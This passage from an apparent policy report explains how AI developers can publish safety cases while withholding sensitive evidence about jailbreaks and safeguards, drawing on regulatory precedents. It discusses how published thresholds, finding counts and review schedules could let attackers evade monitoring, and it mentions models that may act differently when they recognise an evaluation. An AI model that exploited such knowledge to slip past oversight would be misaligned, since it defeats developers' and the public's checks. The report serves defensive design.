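| Specification, test methods and their validation, batch results | Full | |
| Stability data | Full | |
| Manufacturing process | Flow chart and short description | Details of each step, such as temperatures and reaction conditions |
| Control of critical steps | Whatever is relevant to the seller | The rest |
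| Control of materials, process validation, process development | | Full |

Two exceptions to this table show how the agency weighs secrecy against need. A manufacturer may keep information about an impurity in the restricted part if it relates to the detailed process, but only after showing that the impurity doesn't need to be controlled in the final substance. If nobody will sterilise the finished medicine later, regulators may want the full validation data for the manufacturer's own sterilisation in the applicant's part. In both cases the information is a trade secret, and where it goes depends on whether the applicant needs it to do its job.

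If regulators do not accept the manufacturer's decision to withhold something from the seller, they can ask it to amend the applicant's part. The applicant's part and the restricted part each have their own summary and version number. The manufacturer has to inform sellers and regulators of changes to either part, so a seller can learn that the restricted part has changed without reading it.

The agency does not allow the procedure for biological substances. Tests on the finished substance can't establish its quality by themselves, because the assessor also needs extensive knowledge of how the manufacturer produced it. A seller without that knowledge could not honestly take responsibility for the substance.

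Outsiders can check some claims in an AI safety case without seeing the withheld evidence. For example, anyone with access to an assistant can test whether it refuses a published list of requests, even if the developer keeps its training secret. But the credibility of the claim that no novice will find a way past the safeguards depends almost entirely on how hard and how cleverly the testers looked. For claims like this, a developer can write an excellent public layer and still leave outsiders unable to judge that branch of the argument. It should then tell readers that the claim depends on someone with access to the restricted evidence.

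Some details of the European procedure may change. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, new laws should enter into force in 2026, followed by a transition period until 2028.

### Sanitised security targets

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and payment terminals. The evaluation is based on a document called a security target, which describes the product, the threats to it, the assumptions about its surroundings, the objectives and requirements it should meet, and its security functions. The document also includes a rationale arguing that these fit together. Certification bodies have to publish the security target with their report because buyers need it to use the product securely, but it may also contain design secrets.

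The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *ST sanitising for publication* (2006) permits a public version of a Security Target (ST), called an "ST-lite", with proprietary technical information removed or paraphrased. It sets out the rules for each part of the document in turn.

| Part of the security target | In the public version | Nearest counterpart in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Kept, with a separate identifier for the public version | Name and version |
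| Product description | May lose design details | Description of the system |
| Assumptions, threats and organisational policies | Kept in full | Context |
| Security objectives | Kept in full | Higher goals |
| Security requirements | All kept, though notes and refinements may lose design details | Lower goals |
| Summary of how the product meets them | Must include every security function, but may lose details | Description of the safeguards |
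| Rationale | May lose proprietary information | Strategies and justifications |

The reasons given for these rules are that readers need the assumptions, threats and policies to understand the scope of the evaluation, and the objectives to understand its intention. More generally, the public version must be a "real representation" of the complete one, so it can't leave out anything readers need to understand the product's security properties or the scope of the evaluation. For example, a card might be secure only on the assumption that the bank personalises it in a guarded building, and a buyer who doesn't know this may use the card in a way that nobody evaluated.

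So the arrangement allows cuts to the reasoning but not to the context. A buyer may see every threat and every requirement without seeing the full argument that the requirements deal with the threats. The risk is reduced because evaluators work from the complete security target, including the rationale. A developer whose restricted module has no independent evaluator can't justify cuts to the reasoning in this way.

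The evaluator or the certification body checks that the public version agrees with the complete one, but nobody formally evaluates the public version itself. The certification body approves it for publication, and the certification report refers to both versions. Readers therefore know that a fuller version exists and that someone other than the vendor has compared the two.

The European Union adopted very similar rules in 2024 for its own Common Criteria scheme. The original text, which the EU has since amended, requires the certification body itself to make sure that the two versions agree. It also forbids vendors to reduce the assumptions, threats and policies only "in so far as that information is necessary to understand the scope". The 2006 rules treat all of this information as necessary. The European wording gives a vendor some room to argue that a particular assumption isn't, so the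 2006 rule is the better model for a safety case.

### Leakage through the public layer

An author can restrict the right elements and still reveal their contents in the remaining text, most simply through names. An attacker who sees a module called "Bypasses using translated requests" learns what worked without opening it. American officials have to mark a title or an email's subject line according to what it reveals by itself, and under the eCFR they should keep web addresses unclassified whenever possible. Developers could do the same with module names, file names and identifiers. A dull name like "Safeguard tests A" takes little away from readers as long as the public goal above it is clear.

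The stated reason for withholding evidence can also reveal sensitive information. For example, "withheld until the repair is complete" shows that something is broken. To avoid such disclosures, the Obama administration allowed officials to omit a required marking, such as the reason for classification, if it would reveal additional classified information.

Whether a threshold is safe to publish depends on what it controls. Readers need the score at which the developer would have counted a test as failed, because otherwise they don't know what passing means. This score seldom helps an attacker. But the number at which a safeguard acts can help attackers avoid it. For example, if the public layer states that staff review an account after its tenth suspicious request, attackers will stop at nine requests to avoid review.

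Counts of findings need similar care. If a developer writes "Testers found six ways past the safeguards, and we have fixed five", everyone learns that one still works. A bare total is safer, but an attacker who sees it rise from six to nine just after a model update may guess that the update weakened something. The number of testers and the hours they worked are much safer to publish than the number of successful attacks, and the public can learn a good deal from them about how seriously the developer looked for flaws. Readers will also want to know about the successful attacks, and the developer could promise to publish those results once it has fixed the flaws.

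The hardest leaks to find come from combinations of harmless facts. Imagine a public layer that contains these three statements in different branches:

- Staff review suspicious accounts within one working day.
- Only staff can ban an account.
- Once past the safeguards, a novice could collect all the harmful answers in three hours.

Each might be there for a good reason. Together they tell an attacker to start on a Friday evening.

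American law covers this under a rule called classification by compilation. Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. An author can turn this rule into a test by writing one sentence that states what an attacker would infer from the combination. The facts should stay public unless somebody can write that sentence, in which case the author should remove or blur whichever fact the argument needs least. In the example, "within one working day" could become "promptly" if no public claim depends on the exact time.

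Someone other than the author should probably apply the test. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Classification prohibitions and limitations*, an official who finds that a compilation reveals new information that meets the criteria for secrecy must refer it to someone authorized to make original classification decisions. In a company, whoever applies the test should also know what colleagues have published elsewhere, because the details that complete a compilation may be on a page about rewards for reporting jailbreaks or in last year's safety case.

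No one can check every combination of public statements, since just fifty statements make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. It makes sense to start with statements that support the same goal, because the author has already connected them for the attacker, and then to look at any that give times, numbers or the order in which safeguards act.

### Precise claims and safe claims

Authors worried about leaks will be tempted to make every public claim vague. The table gives three wordings of one claim, using invented figures.

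| Wording | Claim |
|---|---|
| Vague | "The safeguards make misuse impractical for novices." |
| Precise | "A novice using the developer's own service would need more than 100 hours, on average, to get the full set of harmful requests answered, even by the fastest method the testers found." |
| Over-revealing | "A novice would need about 130 hours on average by the fastest method, which is to spread each request over several conversations. About 115 of these go on evading the output classifier and 15 on replacing banned accounts." |

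The vague claim is safe to publish because it contains little information. Two readers could agree with it, with one assuming ten hours and the other a thousand, and almost any test results in the restricted module would be consistent with it. The over-revealing claim gives attackers a method and identifies the safeguard that takes up most of their time.

Attackers who read the precise claim learn only that they face a lot of work. Others can also correct the developer if the claim is wrong. If several outsiders with no special skill each complete the task in 30 hours, the public has good evidence against the claim. A reviewer with access can compare the claim directly with the test log.

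The developer should derive the figure of 100 hours from the argument, as the smallest effort that would keep the risk below the threshold, and fix it before the tests. Readers then learn what the developer needed to show but not how far the result exceeded it, so they can't distinguish a result of 101 hours from one of 1,000. A developer with a comfortable margin could publish a second, higher bound.

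A safe wording must also not hide a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt the claim. Suppose the developer drops the words "even by the fastest method the testers found" because one method took only 20 hours. The shortened sentence may still be true, since the average over all methods may exceed 100 hours, but it no longer supports Barrier because attackers will use the fast method. Rewording can't solve this, so the developer has to fix the flaw or publish a much lower figure, and then check whether the top goal still holds.

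Netkachova and colleagues describe a related tension that exists even without secrecy. A complex safety case can abstract away important details, or include so many details that the important ones get lost. A public layer with fewer and better claims may therefore be easier to check as well as safer to publish.

### Over-restriction and the checks on it

Sceptics will object that the process depends on its first step, in which the developer marks its own material for restriction, and that developers will mark far too much. Employees have reason to withhold too much, because they could lose their job for publishing a dangerous detail, while withholding a harmless one will probably go unnoticed. Companies also have reason to keep information from competitors and to hide embarrassing test results.

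The American experience strongly supports the objection. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls overclassification "rampant" and argues that its causes are structural, since it has persisted under both parties. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 decisions to classify new information and 49 million decisions that carried existing classifications into other documents. Officials therefore copied old restrictions more than 800 times as often as they made new ones, though the figures don't show how many of the decisions were wrong. A safety case that the developer updates with every model could likewise carry restrictions from one edition to the next without anyone reconsidering them.

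The 2009 order already contains most of the checks that one might propose:

- If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, officials must leave it unclassified.
- The official who first classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.
- Officials may not use secrecy to conceal violations of law or administrative errors, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition.
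- Classification has a time limit, usually ten years and sometimes up to 25, with longer periods for a few subjects such as human intelligence sources.
- People with access may challenge a classification without retribution, and an impartial official or panel must be available to review it.

An AI developer could adopt all of these. The time limits would have to be much shorter, with a restriction perhaps ending once the developer has fixed the flaw and confirmed that the same attack doesn't work on other current models. The ban on restraining competition would need an exception if the developer is also withholding trade secrets, which the medicines and Common Criteria rules allow. Trade-secret restrictions should be labelled separately so that nobody can pass them off as safety measures.

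Rules like these have not been enough to stop overclassification in the US government. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, but Harper was still describing the problem sixteen years later. This may be partly because the executive branch writes the rules, applies them and polices itself. Under the order, the rule about cases of doubt creates no rights subject to judicial review. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, wants Congress to set the standards by law and require public audits. She also suggests financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and awards for staff whose good-faith challenges succeed.

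The medicines and Common Criteria systems are more promising in one respect, because the company requesting secrecy needs something from the body that reviews its request. A seller can't market its medicine without authorisation, and a vendor can't publish its shortened security target without the certification body's approval. This gives the reviewer leverage, but only if it is willing to refuse. Where no regulator has such power over an AI developer, the developer could show an outside reviewer every element it marked as unpublishable, with the reason, and agree in advance to publish any disagreement. The choice of reviewer matters, because a national security agency may want more secrecy than the developer does.

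Readers without access to the restricted modules can also put some pressure on the developer, because they can see where the public argument stops. If a restricted module directly supports the top goal, they can ask the developer to publish the claims one level down or explain what an attacker could do with them.

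## What the public reference to a restricted module must say

Once the developer has drawn the boundary, the public argument contains Barrier and the name of a module that outsiders can't open. GSN has no fields for explaining the restriction, so the developer has to add a restricted reference, which is a public entry that stands for the withheld material. In it, the developer explains what the material supports and why readers can't see it.

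This section builds on Barrett and colleagues' advice to acknowledge withheld evidence, explain its role and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access to it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), they add that reviewers should get more access when the deployment decision is more critical. They also see substantial value in publishing the argument's structure, assumptions, limitations and thresholds, and at least part of the evidence, even when some material must stay confidential.

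A usable reference needs more detail than the first two recommendations require. A developer could meet both with one sentence, such as "Further tests, which we cannot publish, show that the safeguards work." Readers would learn that evidence exists and what it is for, but they would have almost nothing to question.

### Eight fields

Each field in the table lets a reader ask a question that the module's name alone would not. "Recommended" means that a published source calls for the field in a similar setting.

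| Field | Question for the reader | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Is this the claim that the public argument needs? | Recommended |
| Scope and assumptions | Does the evidence cover the system and the attackers I am worried about? | Recommended |
| Type and amount of evidence | Could this kind of evidence, in this quantity, establish the claim? | Type recommended, amount inferred |
| Role in the argument | What else fails if the claim is false? | Recommended |
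| Reason for withholding | Is the reason a good one, and does it apply to everything withheld? | Recommended |
| Who may read it | Has anyone independent read it, and how can I apply? | Access recommended, list of readers inferred |
| Version and date | Has the module changed since a reviewer last read it? | System version recommended, module version and date inferred |
| What would overturn it | What should make me stop believing the claim? | Recommended |

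Many of the recommended fields come from Barrett and colleagues' longer list of what developers should give external reviewers. They did not write that list for the public, so including its items in a public reference is an inference. The inference is modest, because a developer can usually fill in these fields without revealing the evidence.

The role field should show whether the module is the only support for its claim. If the red-team module is the only support for Barrier, the top goal fails without it. If a module instead contains a second, independent set of tests, Barrier could lose it and still be supported, though less strongly.

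*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more exact scope statement. Authors would state which system they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which components were running, and what uncertainty remains. Identifying the system matters because testers often use a version of the model that is less inclined to refuse, or switch off the surrounding safeguards. A claim without a scope statement would count as limited in scope, however much evidence its authors disclose.

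The amount of evidence is worth publishing because "red-team tests" could mean two people for an afternoon or twenty people for a month. Publishing the type of evidence lets readers object to it in principle. For example, one of Barrett and colleagues' objections to DeepMind's case is that tests of what a model did on particular tasks can't establish what it is unable to do.

A list of readers can mislead unless it also gives their level of access. The strongest access that Barrett and colleagues describe lets reviewers run the evaluations themselves, inspect transcripts, watch the monitors and change the prompts. If that isn't possible, they suggest a minimum that includes detailed descriptions of the system, representative logs, monitor outputs and examples of failures or near-misses. The statement "A government institute has reviewed this module" could refer to either level of access,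 or to a review based only on a slide presentation.

The last field gives readers a way to challenge the safety case. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would weaken or overturn the conclusion, which changes to the model or its deployment would invalidate the case, and how long the case should hold. For Barrier, the developer could write that the claim fails if novices can get the full set of harmful requests answered in under 100 hours on average, or if the developer offers the assistant through another company's service. Outsiders can watch for both. Some conditions, such as the failure of one particular classifier, will be too revealing to publish, and the reference should then at least disclose that further conditions exist.

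### Labelling claims by tier of evidence

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, list every claim about the safety of a highly capable model and assign each one to a tier.

- In Tier 1, the evidence is public and anyone can rerun the evaluation. The claim gets full ordinary support.
- In Tier 2, publication would create a material risk, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the evidence. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
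- In Tier 3, even confidential review isn't feasible. The claim may stay in the paper as context, but it can't support a conclusion that the model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

Authors would have to justify their choice of tier. The panel could also decide that supposedly sensitive material is harmless and belongs in public.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an invented model, Frontier-7B. The main claim, in Tier 2, is that the model does not exceed a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, judging by its answers to 2,400 unpublished prompts. A Tier 1 claim is that training raised the refusal rate on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94%. A Tier 3 claim, that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation of incidents, may appear only as background.

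For the main claim, the panel receives the prompts, the scoring rules, the score for each prompt, the reasoning behind the threshold and access to the model. The public gets a scope statement, a summary and the panel's verdict, which is that the claim is "adequately supported within the stated scope". The panel adds three caveats:

- The AI model that scored the answers disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors did not carry this error into their threshold calculation.
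- The tests did not give the model any software for acting as an agent, so the result does not cover such use.
- Nobody tested whether the model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation.

An outsider can learn a good deal about the withheld evidence from these caveats. The example's public scope statement lists the scoring model's error rate as "not estimated", yet the panel reports the 8% disagreement. This inconsistency shows why someone with access to the module should check the reference against it. The public summary also calls all three gaps "minor", although the second excludes every customer who runs the model as an agent. The public reference should therefore print the reviewers' caveats in full rather than leave the developer to summarise them.

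The labels would be easy to apply to safety cases. A restricted module that a qualified outside reviewer has examined would be in Tier 2, and one that nobody outside the developer may read would be in Tier 3. Under the proposal's rule, a Tier 3 module could not support a decision to release the model. The rule is severe, but it gives developers a strong reason to find a reviewer.

Enforcement would be harder than at a conference, which can reject a paper, because a developer can publish its own safety case under any label it likes. The proposal estimates that reviewing each submission would take 40 to 60 panel-hours, with five to seven panel members, and it limits the pilot to five papers per review cycle. A safety case with a dozen restricted modules could use up that capacity by itself.

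### Coded reasons in nuclear filings

American nuclear companies already attach a reason to each passage they want to keep secret. eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* requires companies that send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trade secrets or other confidential commercial information to mark the pages that contain it. They must also state the basis for withholding next to the information, or at the top of the page if it fills the whole page. The NRC may publish unmarked documents and has no obligation to check them for secrets.

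Slides by GAIN (2021), a US nuclear innovation programme, explain the usual notation. Square brackets show where the company has removed something, and a code letter gives the type of information. The letters refer to an affidavit that accompanies the filing. In Bowman (2025), in *Affidavit CAW-25-037*, a manager at the reactor company Westinghouse defines six:

| Code | Type of information |
|---|---|
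| a | Distinguishing aspects of a process, component or method |
| b | Supporting data, including test data, that give a competitive advantage |
| c | Information that would save a competitor money or improve its position |
| d | Costs, prices, production capacities, budgets or commercial strategies |
| e | Development plans of potential commercial value |
| f | Patentable ideas |

The letters appear in both the public and the complete version, so someone with access to the complete version can check whether each passage fits its code. Bowman signed the affidavit under penalty of perjury. Under the NRC's rule, the signatory must be an officer or senior manager whom the company has assigned to review the information. AI developers could copy this by naming the official who approved each restriction. Naming the official would complement Barrett and colleagues' advice that the organisation,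 not individual employees, should be the author of a safety case used for deployment.

The NRC decides whether to grant the company's request. It first determines whether the information is confidential, then whether the public's right to understand the basis for a licensing decision outweighs the company's interest. If it refuses the request, it must give reasons and a date for publication. It can also let the parties to a proceeding inspect the material under a protective order. As far as possible, the company must put the confidential information in a separate document, which comes close to requiring a restricted module.

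The rules in force in July 2026 required the affidavit to state the specific harm that disclosure would cause. In August, the NRC (2026) published an amendment that removes this requirement from 26 October unless it received significant adverse comments. The amendment keeps the duty to mark each passage. The NRC cites a 2019 Supreme Court decision that rejected a test of "substantial competitive harm" for confidential information.

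That reasoning concerns commercial secrets, and AI developers should not apply it to dangerous information. A company may own a secret even if disclosing it would hurt no one, but the only safety reason to withhold a jailbreak is the harm that publishing it might cause. If a module is restricted for safety, the public reference to it should therefore state that harm, at least in general terms.

The public reference can use codes to show why material is withheld, because codes are coarse enough to reveal little to an attacker. A developer might use M for details that would help someone misuse the model, S for the security of its own systems, N for classified information and P for trade secrets. If a module contains several kinds of material, the developer can list all the codes in the reference and mark each passage in the module with its code for reviewers to check.

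But readers can't tell from a code what a passage contributes to the argument. A reader who sees Westinghouse's code b knows that the missing text contains supporting data, but not which conclusion the data support. Code c is broad enough to cover almost any useful engineering document. Companies can also avoid marking individual passages. In another affidavit, Westinghouse stated that a filing contained proprietary information throughout and that a redacted version "would be of no value to the public". The developer could still provide a restricted reference in such a case, because they write it separately and don't have to publish any of the original text.

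### Version records and silent revisions

The best evidence for the version field comes from documents that developers publish in full. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (September 2026) examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, in which companies promise how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and respond to the results. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and looked for material changes, those that altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about each change.

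In eight of the pairs, the developer had published such an account. Those pairs contained 392 material changes:

| How the developer's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Named the commitment or its general class, but not what happened to it | 134 | 34% |
| Did not identify it at all | 118 | 30% |

64% of the changes were silent by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient one. The other four pairs, all from xAI, had no account.

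Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes across all twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict standard, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one case, a Google DeepMind threshold gave "2x" the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company replaced it with a threshold that referred only to "historical rates", and its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

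The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. AI models checked the coding, and they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, but agreed far more often about whether the account had pointed to the change at all. The strict rate also falls from 64% to 49% when counting changed sections instead of individual commitments. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and changelog writers may simply be more interested in what they have added.

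Anyone who distrusts a framework's changelog can compare the two versions, as Zhu did, but the public can't do this for a restricted module and depends entirely on the developer's account. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, though a public document, already presents a similar problem. Its changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

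A version number and a date are therefore not enough. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and its direction. The same rule would work for restricted modules, with entries such as "Assumption about the attacker's budget: weakened" or "Test of account bans: removed". These entries reveal little to an attacker. Longer explanations are no substitute for the list. In Zhu's small sample, the strict rate fell as the number of separate items in an account rose, but was only weakly related to the account's length. A reviewer with access to both versions of a module should confirm that the list is complete.

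### Commitments and hash trees

Even a good changelog doesn't help if the developer edits the module without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine framework files that companies had replaced with different text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of the replacements were material.

A commitment makes such edits detectable. It is a short code that the developer computes from the hidden document and publishes. The code comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. One common hash function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters in its usual notation, and altering a single comma in the file gives a completely different result. The procedure has six steps:

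1. The developer saves the module as a single file, *m*, and keeps an exact copy.
2. It generates a long random number of fixed length, called a salt, *r*, and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the salt to the file and computes the code *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
4. It publishes *c* in the restricted reference, next to the version and date.
5. Later, it gives *m* and *r* to a reviewer, or to everyone once the restriction has ended.
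6. The recipient computes H(*r* ‖ *m*) and compares the result with *c*.

If the codes match, the recipient has the same file that the developer committed to, because nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 code. If the codes differ, the file has changed, though perhaps only in its formatting.

The salt prevents an attacker from guessing the file's contents. Suppose the hidden file contains one line giving the number of successful jailbreaks. Without a salt, an attacker could hash that line with 0, 1, 2 and so on until one of the codes matched the published one. With a long random salt, the attacker would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible. The developer should also publish the code somewhere that other people keep copies. Otherwise, the developer could replace both the file and the code without anyone noticing.

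A commitment proves only that the document is unchanged. A developer can commit to a false test log, or to one that omits the worst results. Until the developer reveals the document, outsiders can't tell whether one exists, because 64 random characters would look the same as a real code. The developer could also commit to several versions with different results and later reveal only the most favorable one. Each version of a module should therefore have exactly one published code, and the developer should say in advance who will get to check it.

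Commitments are particularly useful when made before a test. If the developer first commits to the test plan and the pass mark, a reviewer can later confirm that nobody lowered the mark after seeing the results.

If the developer hashes the whole module at once, it has to reveal everything or nothing. A hash tree lets it reveal one item without the rest. For a module with eight test records, the developer hashes each record with its own salt, producing the codes h1 to h8. It then hashes these codes in pairs, such as h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and hashes the results in pairs, such as h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34). Hashing the last pair gives a single code, the root, which the developer publishes.

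To reveal only the third record, the developer hands over that record, its salt and the codes h4, h12 and h5678. The reviewer hashes the record with its salt to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result matches the published root, the record was in the module when the developer published the root. The other seven records stay hidden because their salts prevent anyone from guessing them from their codes.

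Revealing one entry from a set of 2,400, the number of prompts in the Frontier-7B example, would take at most 12 additional codes. A reviewer could therefore spot-check the entries with very little access. If a tenth of the entries had wrong scores, a random sample of 30 would include at least one about 96% of the time. The reviewer has to choose the sample, and only after the root is public. Even then, a spot check can't find a failed test that the developer never put in the tree.

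### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

Two further techniques can show something about hidden material without revealing any of it. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result. For example, the developer could prove that the times in a committed test log average more than 100 hours without disclosing any of the times. In principle, it could also prove that a model with committed weights gave particular answers to committed prompts. Anyone can check the proof, usually quickly, but producing it takes far more computation than the original calculation. The technique therefore suits simple sums over a test log much better than thousands of answers from a large model.

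Secure hardware is cheaper to run. Some processors can isolate a program so that even the machine's owner can't read its data, and then sign a record of which program ran. A developer could load its model and an outside evaluator could load its secret prompts, without either seeing what the other supplied. Vishwarupe and colleagues think such secure enclaves are compatible with their tiers and would strengthen confidential review. The signed record shows that a particular program processed particular inputs, but only if the chip works as its maker claims, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The arrangement therefore replaces some of the trust in the developer with trust in the manufacturer.

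Both techniques verify the calculation but not the inputs. If the prompts are too easy, or the testers never tried the fastest attack, the developer can produce a valid proof of a misleading score.

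## Dependencies between public and restricted modules

A restricted module can be free of mistakes and still leave the public argument unsound, because its conclusion usually depends on conditions that other modules have to meet. Assessors who review each module separately may find nothing wrong in any of them and miss that one fails to meet a condition that another depends on.

### Rely and guarantee conditions

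In Kelly's account, a module relies on certain conditions and guarantees its claims if they hold. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, write such a promise as

K = ({A₁, …, Aₙ}, G)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions and G is the guarantee. A component satisfies the contract K if G holds whenever all the assumptions hold. It can therefore satisfy K even when one of the assumptions is false, and then G may be false too.

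Suppose a restricted module shows that a novice would need more than 100 hours to get the full set of harmful requests answered, assuming that a classifier screens every conversation. A public module shows that the classifier screens every typed conversation. Both modules are sound, but customers can also speak to the assistant, and neither module shows how long a novice who did so would need.

In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), two engineers at the Norwegian company DNV, describe how they first tried to write one argument for a whole self-steering ferry. It needed too many boxes and links, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other. So they divided the argument into contracts. For example, the component that plans the ferry's movements assumes that it receives all the estimated data on obstacles,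 and another component guarantees to provide data on obstacles.

McGeorge and Glomsrud ask whether each contract's guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true, and whether, at each join, the guarantee on one side could be true while the assumption that depends on it is false. On the ferry, somebody has to ask whether the data supplied are *all* the data the planner needs. Nobody can answer that by working inside either module, so each join gets its own assurance module.

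### Contract tables and contract modules

Kelly proposes that engineers record each successful join in a table he calls a contract. The contract below joins the public layer of the misuse example to two restricted modules. One contains the safeguard tests, and the other contains the argument that the testers used the right requests.

| Part of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participating modules | Public layer; Safeguard tests A (restricted); Test requests B (restricted) |
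| Goal that needs support | "The test requests cover everything a novice would have to ask", in Safeguard tests A |
| Goal that supplies the support | "Independent experts found no step missing from the test requests", in Test requests B |
| Context held to be consistent | "The assistant as customers reach it through the developer's own service"; "The March version of the assistant" |
| Evidence held to be consistent | Log of the safeguard tests; report of the experts' review |
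| References resolved | Barrier, which originates in Safeguard tests A and which the public layer cites |

The Industrial Avionics Working Group tried such tables on a safety case for an aircraft system, in work that the Ministry of Defence funded in 2006. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the engineers found it unclear what the tables should cover. The tables were also separate from the argument diagrams, so a reader could not see where the modules connected. Most importantly, the tables had no place for the reasoning that connects two goals. The table above pairs the experts' finding with the claim it supports, but doesn't explain why a review that found no gap is good evidence that there is none.

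The group proposed drawing the contract in GSN instead, and version 3 of the standard allows both forms. A contract module has the goal that needs support at the top and the goals that support it at the bottom, all as away goals. The author can put a strategy and a justification between them and attach the context of every goal. If the contexts are hard to reconcile, the author can add a goal stating that they agree and support it with an argument in another module.

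SCSC gives contract modules no interface, so they can't publish any of their contents to other modules. This is reasonable for a document that only joins other modules, but awkward when one of those modules is restricted. The developer can't publish part of a contract under the standard, so they have to release it whole, withhold it, or write a separate public summary. SCSC recommends adding a table even when the public layer only cites an away goal, which the standard treats as an implicit contract.

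### Contexts that disagree

SCSC describes a claim that must hold seven days a week but is supported by a module that covers only Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid, however good the weekday evidence is. The misuse example could have the same fault if the public claim were that the safeguards work throughout the deployment, but a restricted module depended on staff who review suspicious accounts only on weekdays.

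These two contexts don't contradict each other, since the assistant can run all week while the staff work five days. Checking that both could be true is therefore not enough. Kelly treats consistency between modules as symmetrical. Fenn and colleagues found agreement on collective context "extremely problematic" in practice, because specialists in different fields describe context in different terms. For example, one module's context may include the modes of an operating system that doesn't appear in the other module.

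They replace the search for matching contexts with a more exact test. The supporting goal must satisfy the goal above it throughout the upper goal's context, and all the contexts must be able to be true together. The first condition works in one direction only, so seven-day support is enough for a weekday claim, but not the reverse.

A mismatch can also come from the lower levels of a module's argument. In the avionics example, one module relies on the computer to prevent unwanted communication between applications, and another offers the claim that the computer keeps them in separate partitions. Lower in that second module's argument, a context box limits the claim to two partitions, p and q. Fenn and colleagues therefore include this context in the contract.

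Narrow contexts make mismatches more likely. Kelly imagines one module that assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and another that assumes 20 to 30°C. Each may be a good argument, but together they support the system only at exactly 20°C. He advises authors not to restrict context more than they must, although they can't widen it beyond what their evidence covers.

The public can detect a mismatch if the developer publishes the context of both goals, including any limits that come from lower in the argument. If the interface omits a limit, such as the staff's working hours, someone with access to that restricted module can still find the mismatch, because everyone can read the public layer. If two restricted modules conflict, only someone with access to both can tell.

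### Evidence counted twice

Now suppose Barrier is an ordinary public goal with claims from two restricted modules beneath it. In one module, security specialists argue that the known jailbreaks are slow. In the other, statisticians estimate how long an average novice would take. Both teams used the same log of 40 test sessions, which one team calls "Red-team results" and the other calls "Attack times". The public, however, reasonably sees two independent reasons to believe Barrier.

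If two independent logs each had a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that both were misleading would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, compared with 10% for a single log.

Kelly describes two causes of double counting, though he doesn't use the term. Different kinds of safety analysis can overlap, so the same component failure appears in one module's list of failures and at the bottom of another module's diagram of accident causes. Evidence may also assume that two parts of a system are independent when a model of the system elsewhere shows that they aren't. In the misuse example, two separate test logs could share a weakness if the same AI model scored the answers in both.

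When two restricted modules rely on the same test log, someone who can read only one of them sees the log used once and finds nothing wrong. The public sees only two titles. Published commitments don't reveal the overlap, because the developer hashes each copy of the log with a different salt and gets two unrelated codes. A simple remedy is to give every test one neutral identifier and list the identifiers in each module's public interface. If "T17" appears under both claims, everyone can see that they share a test, and an attacker learns almost nothing. Finding shared testers or a shared scoring method would still require full access.

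The developer should also make "the two lines of evidence are independent" a goal with its own argument, as Kelly's diagram does for functions A, B and C.

### Support that runs in a circle

Upkeep, the claim that the safeguards will stay effective, might rest on a restricted claim that staff will notice any new jailbreak within a day. Inside the restricted module, that claim depends on the monitoring software continuing to work, and the author cites Upkeep to support this. Each step may be valid by itself. If the safeguards stay effective, staff will notice new jailbreaks, and if staff notice them, the safeguards will stay effective. But both conditionals can be true even if the safeguards fail and staff notice nothing.

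In a harmless version, the restricted module instead cites the public claim that the developer pays outsiders for reports of new jailbreaks. The public layer supports this claim with the scheme's published terms. The two modules still support each other, but no goal supports itself, so SCSC's rules allow this arrangement.

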